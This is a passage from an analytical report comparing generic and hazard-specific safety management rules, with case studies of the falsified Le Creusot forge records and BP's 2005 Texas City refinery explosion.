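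A company cannot take this ranking quite literally, because a reactor that never starts is nearly always safer than one that does, and giving safety absolute priority would mean closing. In practice, the company must first make the plant safe enough and may then pursue its other goals within that limit. GSR Part 2 does not define "safe enough" for a vibrating pump, so managers need a technical rule or an engineering analysis to decide.

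Safety can also conflict with security. A guard may want a door locked at all times, while an operator may need to get through it within thirty seconds during a fire. GSR Part 2 requires the company to identify such conflicts and resolve them without compromising either goal.

The company has to analyse any change that could significantly affect safety, including changes to the organisation and the cumulative effect of small changes. This would cover cutting maintenance staff by a fifth, whether all at once or gradually by leaving two more posts vacant each year.

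GSR Part 2 requires a graded approach. The company must document the criteria it uses to decide how strict its management controls should be. These criteria must take account of the complexity of the organisation and its work, the size of the hazards, and what could happen if something fails or somebody does the work badly. Grading saves effort, but if the company underrates a component's importance, every later control on that component will be weaker.

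The IAEA gives particular attention to purchasing. The company remains responsible for safety when it buys equipment or contracts out work, so it must be an "informed customer", with enough expertise to specify what it needs and judge what it receives. The American proposal for buying from ISO 9001 suppliers depends on the same expertise, and the failed dedications in the United States suggest that even experienced buyers don't always have it.

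Everyone in the organisation, from senior managers down, must foster a strong safety culture. Senior managers must regularly commission assessments of the culture and of their own leadership, involve recognised experts in the self-assessments, and communicate the results at all levels. They must also arrange self-assessments and independent assessments of the management system as a whole. Assessors count as independent if they do not take part in the work they assess, even if they are employees of the company.

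An inspector can fairly easily check whether a company has commissioned a culture assessment, but will find it much harder to judge whether the culture is good. Employees who are afraid to report a problem to their manager may also be afraid to mention it in a survey. The requirement is still worth having, because a company that never assesses its culture will learn even less about it, but it doesn't give a regulator a clear standard to enforce, unlike a rule about independent inspection.

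The IAEA brochure *Leadership, management and culture for safety* describes these three elements as interrelated and says that none can be effective without the others, which means a formal management system is not enough on its own.

### The technical requirements beside it

Very little in GSR Part 2 is about reactor technology, and most of it could apply to the chlorine firm with a few changes of wording. The IAEA puts its technical requirements in other documents. Its guide for companies that run reactors, *The Operating Organization for Nuclear Power Plants*, refers to SSR-2/1 for design, SSR-2/2 for commissioning and operation, and GSR Part 2 for management. The IAEA means these documents to work together, and it harmonised the 2016 edition of SSR-2/2 with the design requirements and the then forthcoming GSR Part 2, as its *Safety of Nuclear Power Plants* explains.

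The design rules in SSR-2/1 include the single failure criterion, under which each safety group must still do its job if any one component in it fails. A safety group is the set of equipment that together performs the safety actions needed after a particular event, such as a broken cooling pipe.

Suppose the core needs 100 litres of water per second after a pipe breaks. A design with two pumps that each deliver 50 litres per second fails the criterion, because losing either pump would leave the core with half the water it needs. Two pumps of 100 litres each would pass, and so would three of 50. But if the two larger pumps send their water through the same valve, the design fails the criterion, because that valve could stick shut and block both.

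As with the chlorine firm's relief valve, a well-run management process could still approve the one-valve design, but a reviewer who applies the single failure criterion would reject it after looking at the drawing.

The criterion gives less protection when failures share a cause. If each pump fails to start once in a hundred attempts and the failures are independent, both will fail together only once in ten thousand attempts. But if both pumps contain bearings from the same bad batch, they may fail together far more often. SSR-2/1 has a separate requirement on common-cause failures, and designers can reduce the risk by using different types of pump. Good control of suppliers, which is a management task, also helps.

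A reactor also has only one pressure vessel, the thick steel container that holds the core. The vessel has no backup, and the emergency cooling system could not cope with a large rupture. The vessel's safety depends on good steel, careful forging, thorough testing and records of what the manufacturer did. Quality assurance therefore matters most for the parts that designers cannot duplicate.

GSR Part 4 covers safety assessment, the analysis of whether a particular plant is safe. Poghosyan (2025), in *IAEA General Safety Requirements GSR Part 4 (Rev.1) Safety Assessment*, explains that it applies to all facilities and activities, with a graded approach, and that the assessment takes place before the plant is commissioned. An assessment of the cooling system, for example, would examine how much water the core needs and whether the pumps can deliver it. The management system is meant to ensure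 that competent people do this work and that somebody acts on the results.

### The legal force of IAEA standards

Under the IAEA's Statute, its safety standards, including these requirements, bind the agency in its own operations and states in operations that the agency assists. Otherwise, each government decides whether to apply them to its reactors. It can copy a requirement into law or a licence, write its own version, or do neither.

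Safety requirements use "shall", and safety guides use "should". Neither is legally binding on a company until a government, regulator or contract makes it so. According to Danielson, a state could use GS-R-3 to set its own rules, a customer could make it a term of a contract, and a company could adopt it voluntarily. A customer can also require ISO 9001 in a contract, and a company can adopt it voluntarily.

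A rule can therefore be specific to a hazard without being binding. Appendix B is narrower than GSR Part 2, but an American reactor operator that neglects Appendix B breaches its licence. A company could ignore GSR Part 2 without legal penalty in a country that has not put it into law, though the company might have trouble finding lenders, partners or insurers.

### What the IAEA adds to ISO 9001

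Many nuclear companies already had ISO 9001 systems when the IAEA introduced GS-R-3, so they needed to know how much to change. *Management System Standards* (IAEA Safety Reports Series No. 69, 2012) identifies the main differences between GS-R-3 and the 2008 edition of ISO 9001. It also gives guidance on adding safety requirements to ISO 9001 "to ensure that safety can be achieved". The IAEA was evidently willing to let companies build on their ISO systems if they made these additions.

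The most basic difference is that ISO 9001:2008 focuses mainly on satisfying customers and meeting the requirements that apply to the product, while GS-R-3 makes safety the main purpose of the management system, whether or not customers ask for it. A power station's customers want cheap, uninterrupted electricity. They also want the reactor not to release radioactive material, but this isn't a property of the electricity they buy, and ISO 9001 covers it chiefly through legal requirements.

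The requirements of the two standards also scale differently. Under ISO 9001:2008, a company could vary its documentation according to its size, the complexity of its processes and the competence of its staff. GS-R-3 adds the consequences of failure to these factors. A small firm that makes one simple bolt might need little paperwork under ISO 9001, but GS-R-3's graded approach could require a lot if the bolt holds part of a reactor's cooling system. The 2008 edition of ISO 9001 also had no requirement on safety culture. The 2026 edition's new emphasis on quality culture narrows this gap, but a culture of careful workmanship might still not lead an operator to shut down a profitable reactor.

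The IAEA's newest guide, *Leadership, Management and Culture for Safety* (2026), also lets companies build on an ISO 9001 system. The agency published it in May 2026 to help organisations meet GSR Part 2, having developed it as DS513 to replace a guide from the time of GS-R-3. The late draft, IAEA's *Leadership, Management and Culture for Safety* (2025), mentions ISO 9001 in a single paragraph, as an example of a standard that an organisation "may also use" to help develop its management system. The IAEA does not offer a certificate as proof that a company meets GSR Part 2.

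The draft is much more detailed than GSR Part 2 on how managers should behave. It says they should spend time in the workplace, respond promptly to safety concerns, explain their decisions and avoid performance targets that discourage safe behaviour. For example, a manager who receives a bonus for finishing maintenance early may be less willing to hear about a crack found on the last day. The draft also says the safety policy should state that schedules do not override safety.

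For purchasing, the draft recommends hold points, audits, clear criteria for accepting deliveries, and a process for reporting counterfeit, fraudulent or suspicious items. The reporting process helps only after someone has noticed a problem, such as a false test certificate.

The guide's appendix contains a safety culture framework with ten traits, including a questioning attitude, leader responsibility, conservative decision making and the freedom to raise concerns. The traits come from a model that the IAEA issued in 2020. The agency wrote it for translation into other languages and cultures and for use in facilities other than power plants, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA launches tool for enhancing safety culture*.

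Some parts of the framework, such as the call for a respectful workplace, are vague enough that almost any company could claim to comply. Other parts are quite specific. The organisation should have at least one confidential way to raise concerns that is independent of line management, and people should establish that an action is safe before they proceed, "rather than proceeding until proven unsafe". An inspector can check whether the confidential channel exists, how many people have used it and what happened afterwards. The draft also advises assessors to combine surveys with interviews, observation and documents, which makes it harder for a company to rely on favourable survey results.

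All this advice follows the graded approach. A simple facility with a low radiation risk may keep fewer documents and assess its culture less formally, but an organisation that runs a reactor would have trouble justifying doing the same.

### ISO 19443

The IAEA's requirements are aimed mainly at nuclear licence holders and their regulators, but thousands of other firms make the pumps, cables, forgings and software. A conference poster, *QM and SC in the nuclear industry*, called for an ISO standard for nuclear companies' management systems, with commercial certification bodies assessing compliance. It noted that one of these bodies, Bureau Veritas, had 66,500 staff in 140 countries. It concluded that the standard would make management systems efficient and so produce a strong safety culture.

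The argument about capacity is reasonable, since no nuclear regulator has nearly that many people. But most certification staff know little about reactors, and the final inference, from certification to a strong culture, is much too quick. Companies can hold a certificate for years without their employees feeling free to report mistakes. If certification reliably produced a strong culture, the IAEA would hardly need separate requirements for leadership and culture.

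In 2018 ISO published ISO 19443, a standard for organisations that supply products or services important to nuclear safety. It is narrower than the poster's proposal because it covers only the supply chain, not the whole nuclear enterprise. It keeps the clauses of ISO 9001:2015 and adds nuclear requirements to them.

The valve maker from the American case, for example, must go beyond its ISO 9001 system and use information from its customer to identify which items and activities are important to nuclear safety. The list would include the valve's body, stem and motor, but probably not the paint on its handle. The firm then matches the strictness of its controls to each item's or activity's importance to safety.

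It also has to promote a nuclear safety culture. In a valve factory, for example, a machinist who finds a small crack in a casting can grind it smooth and meet the day's target, or he can stop and report it. He is more likely to report it if he knows that the valve may one day be needed to cool a reactor and if his supervisor won't punish him for the delay.

The firm must also take precautions against counterfeit, fraudulent and suspect items. It might buy steel only from approved mills, compare each certificate with the mill's own records, and test samples of the metal. Without these checks, a dishonest dealer could sell it ordinary steel with a forged certificate, and a valve made from that steel could be too weak even if it matched every drawing.

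ISO 19443 has an advantage over a set of contract terms because it is permanent and common to many customers. A supplier with twenty nuclear customers could show them all the same system, and its staff would work under the same rules between nuclear orders. This answers part of the complaint about NEI 22-04, which could leave such a supplier with twenty different sets of additions. ISO 19443 should also cost an ISO 9001 firm less than a separate nuclear programme because it shares most of its clauses with ISO 9001.

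But ISO 19443 is a management standard, so the buyer must still supply the technical requirements and verify that the valve meets them. A certifier can confirm that the supplier has a process for identifying important items, but may not know enough about the reactor to notice if the supplier left one out. The NRC has not endorsed the standard as a way to satisfy Appendix B, so an American buyer cannot rely on it alone.

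### The falsified records at Le Creusot

The Le Creusot forge in eastern France has made large steel parts for reactors since the 1960s. The French nuclear company Areva bought it in 2006. French rules for nuclear pressure equipment required the manufacturer to limit variations in the steel of the most important parts. In late 2014, tests for the new reactor at Flamanville revealed a zone of steel with too much carbon, which makes it less tough. In April 2015 ASN, then France's nuclear safety authority, announced the anomaly in the top and bottom heads of the Flamanville pressure vessel.

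ASN asked Areva to review manufacturing quality at its plants. At the end of 2015 it told the company to extend the review of Le Creusot back to at least 2004, when the forge made its first parts for Flamanville-type reactors. On 25 April 2016 Areva reported irregularities in the manufacturing checks on about 400 parts produced since 1965, about 50 of which appeared to be in service in French nuclear plants. ASN described the irregularities as inconsistencies, modifications or omissions in the production files, concerning manufacturing parameters or test results.

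An "irregularity" isn't always fraud, since a missing page may be an accident. But Areva said in May 2016 that somebody might have falsified some of the documents, and it began a review of 6,000 files from 1965 to 2013, as De Clercq reported. The Paris prosecutor opened an investigation that December.

ASN's *Areva NP's Creusot Forge Plant* gives an early count of 87 irregularities that concerned operating reactors run by EDF, the French utility, and 20 that affected equipment for Flamanville. ASN later put the first figure at 89. These figures count irregularities in French equipment, so they are consistent with the 400 parts, which included parts outside France's operating reactors.

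A false test record can survive an audit. Suppose a specification requires a steel sample to withstand a certain force, the sample breaks slightly below it, and an employee records a number slightly above it. The file now contains a signed and dated result that meets the specification. An auditor would have to compare the file with the laboratory's original readings, or test the steel again, to discover the problem. An ISO 9001 certificate offers little protection against this, because a certifier mostly compares records with requirements.

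Sampling alone probably doesn't explain the failure. Four hundred irregular parts against 6,000 files is about one in fifteen. If the irregular files were spread evenly, an auditor who pulled a dozen at random would have had a 56 per cent chance of picking at least one, and ten such audits would almost certainly have included one. The calculation is rough because the 400 came from an early stage of the review and a part is not quite the same unit as a file. But over half a century, customers and inspectors very likely looked at some of these files without seeing what was wrong.

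The case only partly supports nuclear rules over generic ones, because France had had a ministerial order on quality in nuclear installations since 1984 and it did not prevent the irregularities. The regulator, ASN, had also warned about the forge in letters over ten years, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. In December 2005 ASN told EDF about manufacturing irregularities there, said that they raised questions about the quality of the forge's work, and urged EDF to monitor it closely. The full review came another decade later.

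The discovery came from a technical requirement on the steel, followed by a review in which Areva's staff found the irregular files. The regulator, ASN, had demanded that review. According to De Clercq, an outside audit by the inspection company Apave couldn't reach an overall conclusion about the forge's work before 2010. This suggests that it is difficult to establish what happened from old records, even when they are already under suspicion.

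French and foreign regulators, including the NRC, said that the documentation irregularities posed no safety risk. A part with a false record may still have comfortably exceeded what the reactor needed, but engineers had to establish this afterwards, part by part, when the original file should have shown it. Two EDF reactors stayed shut for months after the discovery of problems with components from the forge.

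ASN then used powers that a certification body doesn't have. It asked EDF to review all the manufacturing files for parts from the forge, not just the suspicious ones, and allowed EDF to restart its reactors only after ASN had received specific results, according to ASN's *Review of manufacturing files for components produced on the Le Creusot sites* (2017). A certifier can suspend a certificate, and the forge may lose some customers as a result, but a certifier can't keep a reactor shut until someone has reviewed the files for parts made decades earlier.

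Other countries' reactors were exposed to the same problem through their suppliers, so their regulators joined the investigation. ASN's *Multinational inspection of AREVA NP in its Creusot Forge plant* describes an inspection from 28 November to 2 December 2016, which ASN led with inspectors from the United States, Britain, Canada, China and Finland. They used common quality criteria for inspecting nuclear suppliers and examined, among other things, how Areva was reviewing the files. The American regulator now proposes to reduce its oversight of suppliers. Le Creusot is a reason for caution, although years of French oversight had failed to reveal the extent of the problem.

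Areva submitted an action plan in August 2016, and commercial production at the forge stopped late that year. *French Le Creusot forge to restart work*, in Nuclear Engineering International, quotes ASN as finding "major organisational and technical malfunctions" there in 2015 and 2016. ASN set conditions for restarting the forge and promised tighter control afterwards. It also changed its own checks and how nuclear licensees monitor their contractors and subcontractors. By the time the forge was approved to resume production for French reactors, its owner, renamed Framatome, said the improvement plan was 90 per cent complete, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

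ISO 19443 might have helped slightly at Le Creusot. Its safety culture requirements could have made an employee more willing to report a changed test result. But the certified firm runs the standard's fraud precautions itself, so they are better suited to catching a dishonest subcontractor. The false records at Le Creusot came from inside the forge, so a customer who wanted protection needed to witness the tests, see the laboratory's original data, or cut a sample from the steel and test it independently.

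## United States chemical plants: the OSHA process safety standard and the Texas City explosion

American refineries and chemical plants work under a federal rule aimed at their worst accidents. OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, published it in February 1992. According to OSHA's *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992), the rule protects employees by preventing chemical accidents or limiting their consequences. It covers process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases from industrial processes, rather than the falls, cuts and sprains that make up most worker injuries.

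The OSHA process safety standard had been in force for almost 13 years when an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people on 23 March 2005. The refinery was therefore subject to a hazard-specific rule, though people often cite the accident to show that general safety management is not enough.

### When the standard applies

The standard, 29 CFR 1910.119, covers any process that contains at least a threshold quantity of a listed chemical. The current text, in eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, lists well over a hundred toxic and reactive chemicals. The threshold is 100 pounds for phosgene, 1,500 pounds for chlorine and 10,000 pounds for pure ammonia. For flammable gases and many flammable liquids, it is 10,000 pounds, or about 4.5 tonnes.

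The chlorine firm from the first section holds sixty tonnes, about 88 times the threshold. Dividing the chlorine among a hundred small tanks side by side would not exempt the firm, because connected vessels count as one process, and so do separate vessels close enough for one release to involve them. The firm could avoid the standard by keeping less than the threshold amount, and OSHA's guidance encourages small firms to consider reducing their stocks. A firm with 1,400 pounds is outside the standard, although a leak could still kill someone. The European Union's Seveso rules also depend on threshold quantities.

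### The 14 elements

An employer with a covered process has 14 sets of duties. Many of them resemble clauses of ISO 45001.

| Element | What the employer must do | Nearest counterpart in ISO 45001 |
|---|---|---|
| Employee participation | Consult workers on hazard analyses and the rest of the programme | Consultation and participation |
| Process safety information | Compile data on chemicals, operating limits, equipment and relief systems | None, beyond general rules on documents |
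| Process hazard analysis | Have a qualified team analyse each process by a recognised method | Hazard identification, with no set method |
| Operating procedures | Write steps for each phase, including startup, and certify them yearly | Operational control |
| Training | Train operators and refresh the training at least every three years | Competence |
| Contractors | Check their safety record and tell them about the hazards | Control of contractors |
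| Pre-startup safety review | Confirm that a new or modified plant is ready before chemicals enter | None |
| Mechanical integrity | Inspect, test and repair specified kinds of equipment | None, beyond operational control |
| Hot work permit | Issue a permit for welding and similar work near a process | None |
| Management of change | Review the safety effects of a change before making it | Management of change |
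| Incident investigation | Begin within 48 hours, including for serious near misses | Incident investigation, with no fixed deadline |
| Emergency planning | Plan for the whole plant, including small releases | Emergency preparedness |
| Compliance audits | Audit at least every three years and correct the faults | Internal audit |
| Trade secrets | Give people doing safety work the information they need, even if secret | None |

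Nine of the 14 have a recognisable counterpart, though OSHA's version is usually more definite. But apart from the thresholds, the standard contains hardly any technical limits. It doesn't specify how large a relief valve must be, for example, but requires the employer to keep the relief system's design and the basis for that design on file. The employer must also document that its equipment follows "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices", most of which are written down by industry bodies such as the American Petroleum Institute (API). Like the nuclear rule Appendix B, the OSHA standard is largely a management rule for particular equipment, used alongside separate technical standards.

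In a process hazard analysis, a team tries to identify what could go wrong. The team needs expertise in engineering and operations, at least one employee who knows the particular process, and someone who knows the analysis method. One accepted method is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which the team applies guide words such as "more", "less" and "no" to each part of the plant. At the chlorine firm, "more level" would lead the team to ask what could overfill the tank, which devices would prevent it, and what would happen if they failed. The team must also consider earlier incidents with catastrophic potential, human factors, and siting, meaning where buildings and people are relative to the process. The employer must address the recommendations promptly and have a team update the analysis at least every five years.

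The mechanical integrity element requires the employer to keep pressure vessels, tanks, pipes, relief systems, pumps, sensors and alarms fit for service. The employer must write maintenance procedures, train the people who use them, and test equipment at intervals consistent with good engineering practice. If a test reveals a fault outside acceptable limits, the employer must correct it before using the equipment again, or keep the operation safe until it makes a timely repair.

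Management of change applies to changes in chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures, and in facilities if they affect a covered process. Before making a change, the employer must consider its technical basis, its effect on safety, which procedures need rewriting, how long the change will last and who must authorise it. Replacements in kind, which meet the existing design specification, are exempt.

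The chlorine firm's faster filling pump would not be a replacement in kind. The information that the firm must update after a change includes the relief system's design basis, so an engineer should revisit the valve calculation as part of the review. Four signatures on a change form would not satisfy the rule if nobody had done the calculation. ISO 45001 also has a clause on change, but under it the firm must work out for itself that the pump affects the relief valve.

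The pre-startup safety review comes last, just before hazardous chemicals enter the process. The employer must confirm that construction matches the design, adequate procedures are in place, operators have finished their training, and the recommendations of the hazard analysis or the change review have been dealt with. OSHA requires this review for new plants and for modifications large enough to alter the process safety information. It does not clearly require one when an employer restarts an unmodified unit after maintenance, as BP did at Texas City.

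The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a companion rule, the Risk Management Program, for harm beyond the plant's boundary. The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 required both rules. The EPA rule requires a company to estimate how far a worst-case release could reach, prepare for an emergency and file a plan with the agency. Its prevention requirements for the more hazardous processes largely match OSHA's, and OSHA's guidance recommends merging the two into one programme.

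### The morning of 23 March 2005

The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal agency that does not regulate companies, spent two years investigating the Texas City explosion. Its report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), draws on 370 interviews and more than 30,000 documents.

The explosion began in a unit that made high-octane components for petrol. A 52-metre distillation tower in the unit separated light hydrocarbons from heavier ones. Operators needed to keep only a few metres of liquid in the bottom. Its level transmitter measured only a 1.5-metre span within the lowest 2.7 metres, and two separate alarms were meant to sound at 2.3 and 2.4 metres.

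After a month of maintenance, the night crew began filling the tower at 2:15 a.m. The first alarm sounded, but the second, which was defective, did not. The operator stopped at a reading of 99 per cent, when the liquid was already about four metres deep. The written procedure called for 50 per cent, but operators had learned to fill the tower higher because the level often dropped during startup and a loss of flow could shut down the furnace.

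The operator who had filled the tower left early. The day-shift operator who replaced him had a one-line logbook entry to go on and knew little about what the night crew had done. After a confused discussion about which storage tanks were full, he closed the valve that let liquid out of the bottom of the tower. He restarted the feed at 9:51. For about three hours, liquid went into the tower and almost none came out.

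The day operator relied on the transmitter, which technicians had not calibrated for the density of the hot liquid. Its reading fell as the tower filled.

| Time | Transmitter reading | Level the reading implied | Actual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 2.6 m | 20 m |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 2.6 m | 30 m |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 2.4 m | 43 m |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 2.4 m | 48 m |

The control screen did not show the imbalance between the flows in and out clearly enough to warn him. The one supervisor on the shift who knew the unit had left at 10:47 for a family emergency, and nobody with technical training replaced him. The operators had probably worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row.

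Shortly before one o'clock the operator became worried about the lack of outflow and opened the valve. This made things worse for a while, because the hot liquid leaving the tower warmed the incoming feed through a heat exchanger. The liquid in the tower expanded and began to boil, and at 1:14 it spilled over the top into a pipe that ran down to three relief valves.

The relief valves opened as designed and released about 196,000 litres in six minutes into a drum with a tall stack. This system dated from the 1950s and could hold about 86,000 litres. Some of the liquid drained into a sewer, but the drum and stack still filled up. Hydrocarbons erupted from the open top of the stack and fell to the ground, where they formed a vapour cloud. An idling diesel pickup truck probably ignited the cloud at 1:20.

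All 15 of the dead were contractors in or near office trailers, the closest of which stood 37 metres from the drum. They were working on jobs unrelated to the startup. The explosion injured another 180 people, damaged houses up to three-quarters of a mile away, and forced 43,000 people to stay indoors.

### The hazard analyses and the overdue maintenance

Teams at the refinery carried out HAZOPs of the unit in 1993, 1998 and 2003, as the OSHA standard required. No team recognized that an overfilled tower could send liquid into the drum and out of the stack. The 1993 team listed the tower's level instruments as a safeguard against overfilling, and a separate review of the relief system concluded that overfilling was not credible because of those instruments. But nobody put the instruments on the refinery's list of critical equipment, so maintenance staff didn't know how much depended on them.

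By 2005 those instruments were in poor condition. The sight glass, a window for checking the level by eye, had been too dirty to read for several years. Operators had reported that the transmitter was inaccurate, and leaking valves had prevented its repair. Workers replaced the valves during the maintenance shutdown, but supervisors then decided there was no time to repair the transmitter before startup. On 22 March a supervisor told technicians to stop checking the alarms because the unit was about to start. He then initialled the procedure to record the checks as complete.

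This seems to violate a rule that requires employers to correct such faults before further use or make operation safe in the meantime. Earlier incidents should also have been a warning. The stack had released flammable material eight times in previous years, but the refinery investigated only two of the releases as safety incidents. In the five years before the explosion, operators had filled the tower beyond the transmitter's range in more than three-quarters of startups.

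The technical standards also had gaps. API's guide to pressure relief covered 16 causes of excessive pressure but left out overfilling a vessel with liquid, which is what happened at Texas City. An engineer who followed the guide carefully could still have missed that hazard. Because OSHA relies on good engineering practice instead of setting its own technical limits, a gap in an industry guide can become a gap in what the law effectively requires.

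The drum was a known problem. OSHA cited a similar one at the refinery as unsafe in 1992, when the oil company Amoco owned the site. OSHA withdrew the citation in a settlement, after Amoco argued that the design was consistent with industry standards. In 1997 Amoco replaced the drum and stack with similar equipment and did not add a flare, which would have burned off the vapour safely. BP took over the site after merging with Amoco in 1999. Its engineers proposed a flare in 2002, but the company chose a cheaper option. Management of change works best on newly introduced hazards and does much less about old ones that everybody has become used to.

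### The trailers and the skipped review

BP put the trailers near the unit because it was convenient for contractors working across the road. Under the company's rules, placing a trailer there was a change that needed a review. In September 2004 a team reviewed the first one, a double-wide trailer, and correctly noted that it was within 350 feet of a process unit, which meant that the siting needed further analysis. Nobody on the team knew how to do this analysis, so they attached a drawing of the trailer's interior instead.

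Contractors moved in that November, before the unit's superintendent had approved the change and while two safety actions were still open. Early in 2005, BP added nine more trailers without any review.

A better review might not have kept all the trailers away. The 350-foot distance only triggered an analysis and did not prohibit trailers. The API guide on locating buildings set no minimum distance and let companies choose many of their own criteria. Its damage data came mostly from conventional buildings, which are stronger than trailers. A ban on occupied trailers within a fixed distance would have required much less judgement from the review team. BP adopted such exclusion zones after the explosion.

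BP also had a pre-startup review that went beyond OSHA's. For two years the refinery had applied it to every restart after major maintenance, even if the unit had not been modified. A technical team had to check the alarms and instruments, and senior managers had to confirm that people not needed for the startup had left the area. If BP had followed this procedure in March 2005, the trailers would probably have been empty, and someone might have insisted on a working transmitter.

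That area's process safety coordinator did not realise that the review applied, so nobody carried it out. This was more clearly a failure to follow the company's own practice than a breach of the federal rule. The case somewhat supports general management, because the company had looked beyond the legal minimum and designed a better safeguard than OSHA's.

### Why the injury rate was misleading

Managers had reason to think safety was improving, because the refinery's recordable injury rate (injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers each year) was low and falling. In July 2004 the site reported its "best ever" rate to a visiting BP executive. On 17 March 2005, six days before the explosion, the refinery's head told supervisors that the year's safety performance might be the best ever.

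Reducing injuries is worthwhile, but the injury rate does not count dangerous errors or equipment failures that hurt nobody. Suppose a refinery has 1,800 workers and 18 recordable injuries a year, a rate of 1 per 100 workers. If operators overfill a tower ten times and nobody is hurt, the rate stays the same. If the company provides better gloves, the rate may fall even while alarms stop working.

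Measures of process safety at Texas City were getting worse. Leaks and other losses of containment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. The refinery completed 95 per cent of its process safety actions on time in 2002, but only 79 per cent in 2004. The site's process safety manager said this decline followed the removal of on-time completion from the bonus formula in 2003. Three workers died in 2004, two of them in an accident that the CSB classed as a process safety failure.

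For 2003 and 2004, half of the bonus at the refinery depended on costs and a tenth on safety, which was measured only by the injury rate. BP executives considered intervening further at Texas City but decided against it because injury rates had improved.

BP's own process safety engineers had already identified this weakness after three incidents at its Grangemouth refinery in Scotland in 2000. They wrote that days away from work were a poor guide to process safety and recommended separate indicators for major hazards. One of them was the process safety manager at Texas City.

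BP appointed a panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine safety at its five American refineries, as the CSB had recommended. The panel reported in January 2007 that all five had significant process safety problems and that relying on injury rates had impaired BP's view of the risks. One of its ten recommendations was that BP's board closely monitor safety performance, according to the CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels*. The panel was not asked to find the root causes of the explosion, so its findings support the CSB's account of BP's management more than the CSB's account of the accident.

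### Whether better general management would have prevented it

BP's general management system was its own policy, "Getting Health, Safety, and the Environment Right", introduced in 1997. The policy contained 91 mandatory expectations, made the head of each business responsible for meeting them, and required audits and annual reports to the chief executive. These are roughly the requirements of a generic management standard. The CSB's criticisms concern this system and the process safety programme, and do not depend on whether the refinery also held an ISO certificate. ISO 45001 did not exist until 2018. Texas City is therefore useful evidence about general management systems but provides little evidence about the value of certification.

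A defender of generic standards can point out that BP's checks found many problems. A 2001 process safety audit reported that some recommendations from the 1993 hazard analyses were still open. A 2003 audit under the general policy described the refinery's equipment as being in poor condition. A 2004 process safety audit found that many relief valves lacked design calculations and that people at the refinery had known this for about ten years. In a survey of 1,080 employees in late 2004, consultants from the Telos Group found an "exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". The refinery's business plan for 2005 warned that the site would probably kill someone within 12 to 18 months.

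In terms of the plan-do-check-act cycle, BP checked but failed to act. Every generic management standard requires a company to correct the faults it finds and requires senior managers to provide enough resources. BP's own 2002 analysis attributed the refinery's condition to a decade of cuts in maintenance spending. A company that took these two requirements seriously would very likely have repaired the transmitter and finished the missing calculations without any further rule about towers.

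BP's managers acted on some of what they learned. After a review of 35 audits in 2004 found that business units did not understand their major hazards, the executive in charge of refining told the units to concentrate on vehicle safety and the control of work such as lifting. At Texas City, managers expanded a programme in which employees watched each other work, and it produced 48,000 observations in a year. They also punished rule-breaking more strictly. Most of this effort targeted everyday injuries, and the injury rate fell.

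BP's general system helped the managers pursue the goal they had chosen. A generic standard would have allowed that goal, just as it would have allowed the chlorine firm to concentrate on hand injuries.

The process safety standard addresses the specific hazard, and many of the duties BP neglected came from it. But like the rules for generic management systems, it lets a company decide what its directors measure, so both left BP free to judge its safety by the wrong measure. None of the standard's 14 elements requires a company to report leaks, overdue tests or failed alarms to the board, or to consider them when setting bonuses.

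### OSHA's inspections

Inspectors are supposed to notice when managers ignore a hazard-specific rule. OSHA inspected the refinery several times in the years before the explosion, mainly after deaths, but did not recognise the likelihood of a catastrophe. It carried out very few comprehensive process safety inspections anywhere, and only a limited number of its inspectors were trained to do them. EHS Today's *CSB* (2007), a trade press report, gave this enforcement failure almost as much prominence as BP's own failures.

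OSHA chose which sites to inspect partly by their injury rates. BP also judged safety by injury rates, so a refinery with few injuries and many leaks looked safe to both.

After the explosion, OSHA identified 301 violations that it classed as egregious and wilful, its most serious kind, and BP paid a fine of $21 million. The fine was the largest in the agency's history but only about 2 per cent of the refinery's profit in the previous year. The explosion helped show inspectors where to look, but many of the faults were old and well documented in BP's own audits. An inspector who had asked in 2003 for the calculations behind the relief valves could have found that many did not exist.

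The OSHA standard also gives a regulator less control than a nuclear licence does. A plant can start up without OSHA's approval of its hazard analysis, and the employer certifies its own compliance audits, which its own staff may carry out. A refinery would benefit from audits that are both impartial and informed by knowledge of the process. The OSHA standard requires at least one auditor to know the process but doesn't require auditors to be independent, while ISO 45001 requires impartial auditing but no particular knowledge of refineries.

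BP did not follow the process safety standard at Texas City, and OSHA seldom checked. The case shows that a sensible hazard-specific rule can exist for more than a decade without controlling the hazard if the company treats it as paperwork and the regulator rarely checks. It doesn't show that the standard is useless, and we can't tell from one explosion how many others the standard has prevented. The case is also evidence against the idea that a general management system will find and control the worst hazard on its own, since BP's system identified many of the problems but led the company to focus mostly on other things.

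### What ISO 45001 leaves out

ISO 45001 is meant to prevent work-related injury and ill health, which includes deaths from explosions like the one that killed 15 contractors at Texas City. A refinery that ignored process hazards would therefore be misapplying it. The standard requires a company to consider emergencies, unusual operations such as startups, and people near the workplace. It also counts near misses as incidents, including releases that hurt nobody.

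The generic management standard leaves out most of the detail that reveals chemical process hazards. It has no list of chemicals or threshold quantities, so a refinery and an insurance office follow the same clauses. It doesn't require a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a file on the relief system, tests of particular alarms or a review before startup. It covers damage to property and the environment only where that damage creates risks to people.

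ISO 45001's clause on change covers the workforce and the organisation of work, while the OSHA standard's list covers only chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures and facilities. The difference matters at Texas City, where BP had cut the central training department from 28 people to eight and generally did not assess how reorganisations and budget cuts would affect process safety. A company that followed both standards would have to review the training cut as well as the filling pump, though someone would still have to recognise that having fewer trainers could contribute to a tower being overfilled.

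### The rules in 2026

As of August 2026, the OSHA standard still has the same 14 elements, and the one on managing change still does not mention staffing or reorganisation. The EPA adopted stricter requirements for its companion programme in 2024, including outside audits at some sites after accidents, but announced in March 2025 that it would reconsider them. The White House's budget request for 2026 proposed closing the CSB. Without it, OSHA and the EPA could still investigate violations of their own rules, but no federal agency would have the specific job of explaining chemical accidents, including those in which the regulators were partly at fault.

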